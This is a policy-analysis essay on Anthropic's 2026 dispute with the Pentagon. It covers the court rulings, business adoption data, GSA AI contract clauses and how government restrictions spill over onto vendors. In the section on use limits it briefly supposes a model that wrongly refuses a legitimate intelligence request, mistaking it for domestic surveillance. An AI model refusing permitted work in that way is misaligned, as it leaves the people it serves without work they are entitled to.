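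Federal agencies then began to return. Judge Lin cited news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Department that had designated Anthropic. The injunction made returning easier, but Mythos's ability to find software flaws probably attracted the agencies more.

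### What did the courts make of the harm?

The government argued that Anthropic continued to speak freely, had risen in value and still had its federal contracts. Judge Lin attributed this to her injunction, as she had the company's revenue growth, and found nothing in the record to suggest that the harm would not return if she lifted it. She also noted that the government had complied with the injunction for more than five months without showing any damage to national security.

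At the March 10 hearing, the government's lawyers had passed up an easy chance to calm customers. Mongan asked for a promise that officials would take no further retaliatory action before the next hearing, and James Harlow of the Justice Department said he was "not prepared to offer any commitments". A lawyer may have good reasons not to bind his client on the spot, but a contractor reading the news that evening would have learned that further action could follow.

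Lin's explanation fits the growth that Anthropic reported in April and June, but it fits March less well. The restrictions were in force for all but the last few days of that month, and the number of businesses paying Anthropic still grew faster than in February. Lin was considering revenue, which a count of paying businesses does not measure. Even so, the March figures are better evidence for the government's case than the later revenue reports it relied on.

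The D.C. Circuit panel that refused to suspend the other designation called the financial risk "relatively contained". It ruled on 8 April, after Lin had blocked both posts, so the business still at stake was probably closer to Ramasamy's $150 million or Rao's hundreds of millions than to Anthropic's figure of billions. The two courts therefore disagreed about harm less than their language suggests.

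### The totals kept rising

Outsiders had to rely on payment data for most of the year because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly listed or disclosed its finances (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays the vendor any amount in a given month.

| Month in 2026 | Share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic | State of the restrictions |
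|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | None |
| February | 24.4% | Both posts appear on the 27th |
| March | 30.6% | In force until the injunction on the 26th |
| April | 34.4% (38.5% by the new method) | One designation remains in force |
| May | 41.0% | No change |
| June | 42.4% | Export controls begin on the 12th |
| August | 43.5% | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on the 27th |
| September | 43.8% | The D.C. Circuit rules against Anthropic on the 25th |
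| October | 44.8% | One designation remains in force |

The figures up to April are not comparable with those from May onwards. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced a new method that captures more of large companies' spending. It put May's share at 41 percent, up 2.5 points, which implies 38.5 percent for April instead of the 34.4 percent first published. Subtracting the published April figure from May's gives a rise of 6.6 points, most of which comes from the change in method.

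In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, Kharazian concluded from the March figure that businesses had "shrugged it off", and that this greatly weakened the credibility of the government's threat. The first claim is fair for Ramp's businesses as a whole. The second does not follow, because most of those businesses probably had no defence contract to lose, and contractors could still find the threat credible even if software start-ups ignored it.

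The D.C. Circuit's September ruling gave customers a second reason to worry, but any effect of it is also hard to find. According to Kharazian, Anthropic's share rose 1.1 points in October, more than in September, while OpenAI's did not change. Ramp (2026) also tracks a smaller group of firms that buy AI by the token, the unit of text that models process. Anthropic received 51.3 percent of these firms' token spending in the week that ended on the day of the ruling and 60.5 percent four weeks later. Weekly shares probably vary a good deal, since Kharazian found that over October as a whole, Anthropic's token revenue from Ramp's businesses grew only 0.5 percent and OpenAI's grew 2.1 percent.

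Investors do not seem to have deserted Anthropic either. Rao had warned of a loop in which investors avoid a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid a company that is short of capital. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors by March, against about $5 billion of revenue since it began selling its models, so losing their confidence would have been serious. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it applied on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq, which a company caught in such a loop would have been unlikely to do then. Some of the risks in its prospectus, such as delayed purchases, had already occurred in March.

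### Who is in Ramp's data?

Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use its corporate cards or pay bills through it. They are much keener on AI than American companies in general. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's September figure, 55.9 percent of businesses paying for AI, with the 19.8 percent that reported using it in a nationally representative Census Bureau survey this spring. The two figures measure different things over different periods, so the gap does not prove either wrong, but it does make Ramp's data a poor guide to the average supermarket or machine shop.

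Funding matters even more than industry. In March, 80 percent of venture-backed businesses using Ramp paid for AI, compared with 45 percent of those without institutional investors. Two thirds of the venture-backed firms paid Anthropic. These firms may be less worried about Pentagon rules than an old manufacturing company with one large military customer.

Ramp's data also miss much of what happens further down the supply chain. They leave out AI features built into other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A hospital whose scheduling program runs on Claude pays the software maker, which pays Anthropic. If the software maker switched to OpenAI's model, the hospital would stop using Claude, but its own payments would not change.

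Ramp's adoption figures count customers, not how much they spend, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes, so partial retreats are mostly invisible as well. The financial technology company that halved its contract would still count as one customer, and so would a contractor that removed Claude from its radar software but kept it in the marketing department. Perhaps none of the customers in the executives' examples would have shown up as a loss.

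### How growth can hide losses

Growth in the total number of customers can hide even complete departures. Among 1,000 typical businesses from Ramp's sample, 244 paid Anthropic in February and 306 in March. If 4 percent of customers cancelled in March, as in January, about 10 left and 72 joined. If the dispute had doubled cancellations to 20 but 82 businesses had joined, the March total would still have been 306.

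The total does rule out a mass exodus. If half of February's customers had left, 184 businesses would have had to join in March to reach that total, more than three times the 57 that joined in February. Losing one customer in ten on top of normal cancellations would have required about 96 new ones, which is a lot but not impossible in such a fast-growing market, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed in Ramp's data.

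The market was changing quickly for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon, and Anthropic's growth had begun long before the dispute. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share was below 1 percent in mid-2023, and that by February it was winning about 70 percent of the first-time buyers for whom it competed with OpenAI. Spending by engineering teams, who use AI mainly to write code, grew extremely fast early in the year. Ramp found that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor.

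New models also arrived in the same months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released Fable in June, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and offered free use of its programming tool in the spring. Any of these could have affected adoption more than the dispute did. Publicity from the dispute may also have brought Anthropic some customers who admired its refusal.

The executives' statements show that some deals changed, and Ramp's figures show that many more businesses signed up with Anthropic than left. There is no estimate of how many would have signed up if Trump and Hegseth had never posted, so this evidence does not establish that the dispute reduced Anthropic's customer numbers.

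### A test by federal exposure

The obvious way to estimate the effect is to compare firms with different amounts of government business before and after 27 February. Federal contract awards are public, so Ramp could match them to businesses in its data and sort the businesses by legal distance from the restriction. Suppose the share of defence contractors paying Anthropic rose from 20 percent in February to 22 percent in April, while the share among similar firms with no federal business rose from 20 to 27 percent. The estimated effect on contractors would be 2 minus 7, or a loss of 5 percentage points.

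The comparison should include several months before February, to check that the groups had been following the same trend. It should also treat the periods before and after the 26 March injunction separately, since contractors faced different orders in each. The sample is probably large enough. If 1,700 of Ramp's businesses were defence contractors and a quarter of them paid Anthropic, about 17 would cancel in a normal month. A rise to 34 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

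This test has a serious flaw for measuring over-compliance, because it treats the distant firms as unaffected. If they would have reached 28 percent without the dispute, Anthropic lost 6 points among contractors and 1 point among the distant firms because of the restrictions. The test would give an effect of 5 points, which leaves out the caution among distant firms.

A second comparison could find some of this caution by looking at firms with no federal contracts and comparing those that sell to defence contractors with those that do not. If the first group fell behind the second after February, customers' demands had probably passed caution down the supply chain. The effect might be clearer at a software maker than at a restaurant, so researchers would need to compare firms in the same industry. They would still miss any caution that reached both groups equally, for instance through the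 news.

Ramp's public index divides businesses by state, industry, size and funding, but not by federal contracts, so Kharazian's conclusion about March does not come from comparing federal contractors with other firms. The state figures might allow a crude version of that comparison. Virginia has unusually many defence contractors, so slower growth there than in similar states would be suggestive, although many Virginian firms have nothing to do with the military.

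### Scoring the six predictions

With no such comparison, the customer evidence settles rather little.

| Prediction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal distance | Supported that reactions do not reach zero; untested that they weaken | A few private customers reacted, but nobody has compared rates by distance |
| 2. Regulated firms | Untested | Financial firms dominate the examples, but they are also heavy users of AI |
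| 3. New deals first | Untested | The examples are evenly split |
| 4. Hedges over departures | Weakly supported | Three customers sought easier exits; one switched models for a project and one halved its contract |
| 5. Product lead | Untested | Growth fits the prediction, but nobody has compared losses by task |
| 6. Lasting caution | Untested | The fate of the paused deals is unknown |

The evidence supports prediction 1 only if we accept Anthropic's account of its customers' motives. Accepting it seems reasonable for the financial technology company, which, according to Mongan, "explicitly tied" its cut to the dispute. A lawyer would be taking a large risk by inventing that for a $5 million example. The grocery chain's cancelled meeting is weaker evidence, since companies often cancel sales meetings.

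The table supports Prediction 2 less than it appears to. At least four of the eight individual customers were in finance, and another made drugs. But finance and insurance had the second-highest rate of AI adoption in Ramp's September data, at 73.7 percent, compared with 49.9 percent in retail, so a list of Anthropic's large customers would contain many financial firms even if regulation made no difference. Ramp's March figures also had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in finance, by 52 percent to 46, which does not suggest that regulated firms were leaving Anthropic.

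Four of the customers were negotiating new deals and four were changing existing arrangements. The disrupted talks were worth far more than the contracts that customers paused or cut, which favours prediction 3, but the FDA partner's switch removed an expected $100 million from an existing relationship. Small subscriptions seem to have been unaffected, as predicted.

Prediction 4 seems the best supported, because the evidence comes from executives who had an incentive to show the opposite. They were trying to convince a court that customers were leaving, but most of the customers they cited wanted shorter contracts, exit rights or more time. The evidence covers very few customers, though, and stops in early March.

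The government's interest in Mythos is the most vivid example supporting prediction 5, since agencies told to drop Anthropic came back for a model they wanted. But agencies facing a cyber threat are not typical buyers. A supermarket choosing software to answer customers' emails, for example, can find a close substitute.

Prediction 6 depends on what happened to the customers that paused. In her August ruling, Judge Lin does not mention the $15 million contract or the $50 million talks, and the FDA partner is the only individual customer she mentions when describing the harm. The others may have resumed buying by then, or she may have needed only one example.

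## Does a restriction slow the spread of safety-conscious vendors?

A safety-conscious vendor here is one whose contracts forbid some lawful uses of its model. Such a vendor may still test its models poorly or set unwise limits, and a developer with the best safety research in the industry wouldn't qualify if it sold its models for any lawful use. Most AI companies forbid ordinary customers some lawful uses, so the harder test is whether a vendor keeps its limits when a government objects to them.

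Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon's business. Whether other vendors keep similar limits depends only partly on how the dispute affected Anthropic's sales. The dispute may have driven away cautious customers and attracted sympathetic ones, but it may also have changed the terms Anthropic's rivals accept and the risks that founders and investors will take.

### Is a use limit a veto?

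Hegseth's complaint that no vendor should hold a veto combines an objection about reliability with one about authority. On reliability, Judge Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's opinion, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. On authority, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

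Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the government's case more carefully. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

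The reliability objection applies more to the model's behaviour than to the contract. A commander can plan around a written ban, because everyone knows about it in advance. A model trained to refuse certain tasks is less predictable, since it has to judge whether each request is one of them. An analyst might ask Claude to compare phone records from a foreign city, and the model might mistake the request for domestic surveillance and decline. Testing and a backup model would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't address the objection about authority.

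Anthropic's two limits also differ in how well they answer that objection. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare rests largely on a claim that Claude is not yet reliable enough, and a manufacturer ought to know better than its customers what its product can't do. A crane maker that states its crane's maximum load isn't claiming a veto over construction. The ban on mass domestic surveillance is a political judgement. Anthropic told Reuters that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Many people believe this, but the company has no special expertise in what surveillance a democracy should allow. Anthropic's better argument for this ban is that a seller may normally refuse to take part in things it considers wrong.

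According to NTD, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the bans would have hindered it little in the near term, except through mistaken refusals. The government was defending its right to decide, while Anthropic wanted protection in case the Pentagon later changed its mind.

### Customers lost and gained

Anthropic's executives described customers who paused or cut deals in March, though its total number of business customers kept growing. Reuters reports that Anthropic now says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In March, it had only forecast possible losses to the court. The D.C. Circuit accepted in April that the company was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm" to its reputation and revenue, Bloomberg reported.

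In a brief supporting Anthropic, filed by the law firm BCLP, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argues that the government's actions deny the company the scale it needs to compete with global rivals. That seems doubtful given how quickly Anthropic was adding customers, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

The dispute also brought Anthropic public support. Press reports in early March described a jump in downloads of the Claude app, which reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Some new users presumably admired Anthropic's refusal, but others may simply have heard of Claude for the first time, or been reacting against OpenAI, which had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that weekend. Download counts don't show how many users had each reason.

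Consumer sympathy is also worth much less than business contracts. If the publicity brought a million extra downloads and 3 percent of those users paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic would earn $7.2 million. In March, the dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions over contracts worth about $180 million. If all of those talks had failed, Anthropic would have needed 25 million extra downloads to make up for them. The support may have mattered more in other ways, such as hiring engineers.

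### What did rivals agree to?

Despite sympathy for Anthropic, its rivals accepted the terms it had refused. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" of its models for classified work shortly before Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI also accepted use for all lawful purposes, but with conditions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, and that existing law and policy already reflected both.

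A limit that only repeats the law adds little protection if the law later changes. Suppose Pentagon policy requires a person to approve every strike, and a future Secretary drops that requirement. A contract that only requires following whatever policy is in force would then allow autonomous strikes, while Anthropic's ban would still forbid them. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, which would keep its limit in place. If that works as OpenAI says, its contract includes part of what Anthropic wanted, though it gives the Department more room for interpretation.

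The designation probably didn't cause these agreements. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into all the Department's AI contracts in January, and xAI and OpenAI were negotiating under that policy before Anthropic's designation. But the designation showed them that a vendor that refused could lose more than the contract. A rival that might have asked for firmer limits at its next renewal now has a reason not to.

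### The government's standard terms

In March it looked as if the Pentagon's policy might spread to the rest of the government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies use, published a draft clause for AI contracts called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

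The draft left vendors two ways to keep some limits. It did not require them to retrain a model or change its weights, so a refusal learned in training might have survived even though a written ban would not. An agency and a contractor could also agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a vendor could have kept its limits where an agency accepted them, but it would have had to ask each time.

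The clause would also have affected vendors that had no contract with the government. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for the developer of the model inside its tool, although it had accepted that developer's terms by clicking a box and could not negotiate them. If the developer insisted on its use limits, the company's easiest solution would have been to switch to a model without such limits. Switching would have been compliance rather than over-compliance, and it would have removed use limits from a product with no connection to the military.

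GSA withdrew the broad licence after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version let the government use a model only for the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order. It also exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. Many vendors' use limits don't conflict with a licence like that, because the contract already excludes the uses they prohibit. For example, a contract for summarising benefit claims doesn't allow an agency to use the model to guide weapons.

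The final version of GSA's AI acquisition policy took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA rescinds it or writes a formal rule. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. It no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, unless an officer decides otherwise. The government may now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. Vendors must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently does not regard every limit on a model as an obstacle.

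The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). How much this matters to a safety-conscious vendor depends on what an agency orders. A vendor's ban on surveillance would be irrelevant to most office work but could conflict with an order from an agency that monitors people.

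Critics of the earlier drafts were mostly relieved. They had objected especially to the "unbiased AI principles", rules against ideological bias in models, and GSA removed most references to them. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks the final text offers less opportunity for "political weaponization" but said it leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its vendor.

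GSA dropped its strictest proposed terms after about three months, which is the best evidence that vendors' limits on use can survive outside defence. That evidence does not extend to the Pentagon's own rule, because the rule applies to the customers most likely to want the uses that Anthropic forbids.

### How a vendor can grow while its limits disappear

A vendor's market share and the survival of its limits can move in opposite directions because they depend on different customers. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare has no effect in a supermarket's contract, but in a contract with the Air Force it might one day prevent an attack. A vendor can therefore sign thousands of private customers without its limits affecting any of the decisions they were written for.

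Suppose two vendors share the whole market, and both ban autonomous weapons in their government contracts. The government then demands that they allow any lawful use. Vendor A refuses and loses all its government business to Vendor B, which drops its ban. Meanwhile, the private market doubles, and A has the better product.

| Annual sales | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, private customers | $2 billion | $8 billion |
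| Vendor A, government | $0.4 billion | None |
| Vendor B, private customers | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| Vendor B, government | $0.6 billion | $2 billion |
| A's share of all sales | 24% | 40% |
| Government purchases covered by the ban | 100% | 0% |

A's sales more than triple and its market share rises from 24 to 40 percent, so an investor would say that the restriction had not hurt it. Someone concerned about autonomous weapons would say that the ban had disappeared from every contract where it mattered. Adoption figures like Ramp's can support the first conclusion but are not evidence for or against the second.

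A vendor can also shrink while its limits survive at a competitor, as would have happened if B had kept the ban while taking A's customers. OpenAI's agreement may be a partial example, depending on how firmly its conditions hold.

Commercial growth could still help a vendor keep its limits in the long run. Private revenue pays for better models, and a government that badly wants the best model has less power to dictate terms. Federal agencies' interest in Mythos suggests Anthropic has some of this bargaining power. But an agency's return to Anthropic helps the limits survive only if the agency accepts them. If Anthropic gave them up to win back the Pentagon, its sales would rise, but the limits would disappear faster than if it had stayed out of Pentagon work.

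### What the D.C. Circuit's reading means for other vendors

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for any vendor to enforce its terms against the Pentagon, because officials can now designate a vendor a supply chain risk without showing that it meant any harm. Suppose a company sells the Army mapping software for 500 users, and the program locks out the 501st. The company controls how its product works and declines to provide a function, which seems to meet the majority's definitions, though officials would be unlikely to designate a company over one extra user.

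CCIA argues that the ruling could turn a law meant to guard against foreign espionage into a way to coerce domestic suppliers. It expects commercial technology companies to face more uncertainty when they work with national security agencies. Judge Henderson raised a similar concern in her dissent, writing that, on the majority's view, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Department considers unreasonable.

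If Henderson has described the majority's view correctly, it rewards vendors for weak enforcement. A vendor that is willing to enforce a ban in its contract but has no technical means of doing so would look safer to the Pentagon than one that trains its model to refuse. Vendors could respond by keeping their written policies and removing the technical safeguards that enforce them. GSA's March draft would have pushed vendors the other way, since it overrode written policies but did not require retraining.

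The reply to CCIA is that the government may choose its suppliers. An army that needs a truck without a speed limiter can buy from someone else, and the manufacturer has no right to the sale. Judge Lin and Thayer agree on this but disagree about whether the Department could also designate Anthropic a risk.

If the Department had only ended Anthropic's own contract, contractors could still have delivered products with Claude inside, subject to the same limits. The Department could have prevented this by requiring contractors to supply AI without such limits, as Hegseth's January order had begun to do for AI services. That requirement would have protected military operations about as well as a designation, and it would have alarmed fewer people. A supermarket has little reason to care that the Pentagon prefers another vendor, but it may well worry about a company that the government has formally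 called a security risk.

The ruling also lets a vendor lobby for AI safety without giving grounds for a designation, as long as it doesn't write its views into the contract. This protects companies that want to speak about safety better than those that want to act on it. The full D.C. Circuit may still change this if it rehears the case. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe threats different from the one the Pentagon found.

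### What will founders and investors risk?

Anthropic warns investors in its share-sale prospectus that its positions on safety may draw official action. Nolan reports that the company also says the Pentagon dispute might do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and she lists possible nationalisation among its political risks. These are a few warnings among many, since about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. Even so, investors now have to treat Anthropic's use limits as a possible financial cost.

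For a new vendor, that cost may come mostly from the government's ordinary purchasing terms. Suppose a start-up expects $10 million of profit a year, including $2 million from the government, and the government buys only from vendors that allow any lawful use. Keeping its limits on use would cost the start-up $2 million a year. If refusing to drop them also carries a 5 percent chance of a designation that would drive away half of its private business, worth $4 million, that adds $200,000 to the expected cost, a tenth of the lost government profit. On these assumptions, the government's standard contract terms would discourage limits far more than the threat of designation would.

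The threat would put more pressure on a start-up that couldn't survive the loss. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once, and it won an injunction within a month. A company with six months of cash might run out of money before a judge ruled, even if it was sure to win. Its investors could reasonably ask it to give up its limits before its first bid for government work.

Anthropic's investors seem to have stayed, but the company had one of the world's best models and a fast-growing private-sector business when the dispute began, so its experience is a poor guide to what investors would tolerate from a weaker company. No one has counted the AI start-ups that have dropped use limits since February, or those that never adopted any because of what happened to Anthropic, and founders who choose terms that allow more uses have no reason to announce it.

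## How much power does a government gain over firms it does not bind?

A start-up that drops its use limits before its first bid gives officials what they want without an order, a fine or a lawsuit. Officials gain similar power over a vendor when its customers might leave even though no rule requires them to. The vendor then has to consider the risk of losing those customers, as well as its government contracts, before it refuses a demand.

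The spillover ratio is a rough measure of how much power a government gains over firms it does not bind. It divides a vendor's actual or possible losses outside a restriction's legal scope by the business the restriction bars. At a ratio of 2, the vendor loses two dollars to caution for every dollar it loses to the law.

### Three answers for the March designation

The amount of business the law barred is uncertain. The Standard lists the executives' estimates, which ran from just over $150 million a year for the Department's own contracts to hundreds of millions for all work done for it. The larger estimate is more appropriate because the surviving designation also covers contractors that run Claude in the Department's information systems, so the calculations below assume $500 million.

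Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was roughly $14 billion in February. If every customer had left, the designation would have forbidden about $0.5 billion of the lost business and left the other $13.5 billion legal. The legal scope alone therefore sets a maximum ratio of 27 between the lost business that was still allowed and the lost business that was forbidden.

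The executives' forecast gives a much lower ratio of 5, if their "multiple billions" means a total loss of $3 billion.

Counting only the losses that outsiders can see gives an even lower ratio. The disrupted, paused and reduced deals that the executives described in March total $200 million, excluding the partner on the FDA project, whose customer may have wanted the change. That gives a ratio of 0.4, though some of those deals may have gone ahead later. Total revenue shows no loss, since the annualised figure had reached $47 billion by about the start of June.

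| Basis | Business outside the legal scope | Business legally barred | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the law left alone | $13.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 27 |
| The executives' forecast | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 5 |
| Deals the executives described | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.4 |
| Fall in total revenue | None visible | $0.5 billion | 0 |

If the amount barred were $150 million, the first three ratios would be more than three times as large. The ratio based on the forecast would be 19 instead of 5.

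The zero in the last row is also uncertain. Anthropic could have lost $470 million to caution, almost as much as the law barred, without anyone noticing, because that is only 1 percent of a $47 billion total that had more than tripled. The ratio would then be about 1. Anthropic now says that the designation has cost it billions. If $500 million of that was business the law barred, the ratio would be at least 3. But the company is still in court over the designation and has reason to choose a high estimate.

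The ratio is also a poor way to compare vendors. Kaspersky's was above 800, mainly because its federal sales were tiny. For a vendor deciding whether to give in, the share of its unrestricted business that it could lose is probably more useful. Kaspersky lost about a quarter of that business, while Anthropic's executives feared losing about 19 percent of theirs, at February's rate of sales.

### Why a threatened loss matters

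Anthropic had to answer Hegseth's ultimatum by 27 February, before anyone could know how customers would react. Its fears about their reaction affected its bargaining position, but their actual reaction came too late to do so.

Suppose a vendor thinks it would lose $1 billion by giving up its limits, because staff would resign and customers who valued the limits would leave. Refusing would lose it $500 million of government business. If nothing else is at stake, it refuses. Now suppose its managers also see a 30 percent chance that, if it refuses, frightened customers will take away another $2.5 billion. That raises the expected cost of refusing to $1.25 billion, so the vendor gives in. It would give in at any chance above 20 percent.

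In this example no customer leaves, because the vendor accepts the demand before the restriction takes effect. Measuring the ratio from actual losses would give zero, even though the vendor accepted because of the threat of spillover. Losses appear only when a vendor refuses, so they are a bad guide to how often such threats work.

The government also loses very little when a threat succeeds. It loses more by carrying one out, since the Department gives up a product it wanted and its contractors have to rebuild theirs. And once a vendor has refused and kept growing, the next strong vendor should think the 30 percent is too high. Particle News reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of about $965 billion. That must have made the threat less frightening to other large AI companies, though it does little to reassure a small one.

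### One large example

The United States enforces its sanctions with few penalties. CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019) reports that OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003 and only seven in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to about $8.2 million.

Preble and Early later studied OFAC's penalties against 207 companies between 2010 and 2021. On average, the most prominent American firms paid about five times as much as the least prominent, and among foreign firms the difference was more than eighteenfold. Preble and Early argue that officials choose well-known targets because other companies will remember them. People tend to judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, and when they are frightened they pay little attention to how unlikely the danger is.

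The publicity a penalty receives depends on the name of the company penalized. *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action* (Olson, 2026) compares a $4.14 million penalty paid by Berkshire Hathaway, which produced more than a hundred news reports, with a $5.86 million penalty paid by Generali Global Assistance, which produced seven.

But Preble and Early did not test whether the other companies changed their behaviour. Olson points out that they infer the deterrent effect from psychology. Early and Peterson found that third countries traded less with sanctioned countries when American enforcement was heavier. This is some evidence that behaviour changes, but it does not show whether famous targets deter more than obscure ones.

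Fear may not be needed to explain why whale-hunting works. Total penalties, calculated as the average penalty times the number of cases, were about $3.5 million in 2003 and $58 million in 2018. If the number of firms at risk stayed about the same, a company's expected penalty rose roughly sixteenfold before adjusting for inflation, so even a manager who judged the risk accurately would have become more careful.

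Like the penalty on Berkshire Hathaway, the designation of Anthropic was well publicised, and it became widely known in the AI industry. The government had publicly used its supply chain powers once before, against Acronis, but probably few software buyers heard about it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that officials make a public example to deter third parties, and that the audience here was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

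AI companies saw what happens to a vendor that refuses, but contractors had no such example, because Judge Lin's account of the dispute does not include anyone who lost military work for keeping Claude. If the whale-hunting theory is right, the designation should have influenced vendors more than it influenced their customers.

### Is an AI vendor a central point?

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered another explanation of how a government can influence firms far outside its borders. Many global networks send most of their traffic through a few hubs, even though they look decentralised. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect, or collect information about everyone who uses it, which they call the panopticon effect.

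The standard example is the power the United States gets from the dollar. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Abely and Anderson 2026) describes a tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai that shipped its goods from India to North Korea. The goods never passed through the United States, but the customer paid in dollars, the payment passed through American banks, and the manufacturer agreed to pay $332,500. Abely and Anderson found 127 OFAC enforcement actions between January 2017 and January 2025. Only a fifth relied on such dollar payments, but those cases brought in about 60 percent of the more than $3 billion in penalties and settlements. Without the $969 million settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the share would have been about 87 percent. Some scholars doubt that international law allows the United States to claim jurisdiction on the basis of dollar payments.

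In June, Anthropic was a hub for its two newest models. Fortune (2026) reports that an order about foreign nationals led it to shut off both models worldwide, so the government affected every user by writing to one company. But users could switch to another model the same evening, even if it was not as good, while a bank that loses access to dollars has no comparable substitute. A single AI vendor is therefore a chokepoint for its own models, but it would be one for AI in general only if its models were far ahead of everyone else's.

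The panopticon effect is weaker still in military work, because Anthropic cannot see what the Department types into Claude. It can see much more of what its commercial customers do, and since the summer it has promised to report malicious activity involving its models to the government.

The more dangerous hubs in March were Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon and Google provide much of the computing power that runs Claude, and both also sell cloud services to the Department. On its face, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity required them to choose between the Department and Anthropic. If either had chosen the Department, Anthropic might have struggled to serve any customer, including the supermarkets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which gives some idea of its dependence on a few firms.

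Calculations based on customers leave out this risk. Officials would not have needed to frighten thousands of companies if they could have got two, Amazon and Google, to cut Anthropic off. Neither is known to have done so, and by June both had agreed to supply Anthropic with more capacity. Both had invested in Anthropic and were hard for the Department to replace, so the hubs in this network had power of their own.

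### What the courts allow

American courts have long limited how far officials may press one private party to cut off another. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the commission had set up an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

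In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to financial services. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise the NRA and try to persuade insurers to drop it, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce insurers into punishing its speech.

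Hegseth's commercial ban resembles these cases closely. He publicly told firms that depended on him for contracts to cut off a company whose statements he had just attacked. Public pressure like this is easier to prove than pressure applied in a private conversation with an insurer. Judge Lin cited *Vullo* only on a narrower point, that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships instead of its speech. She decided the case as one of direct retaliation against Anthropic.

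The formal designation fits *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* less well. Congress gave the Secretary the power to exclude risky products, and any buyer may turn down a supplier. The two cases apply only if officials were trying to suppress speech, and the D.C. Circuit found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They apply even less to a supermarket that drops Claude after reading the news, because no official threatened the supermarket.

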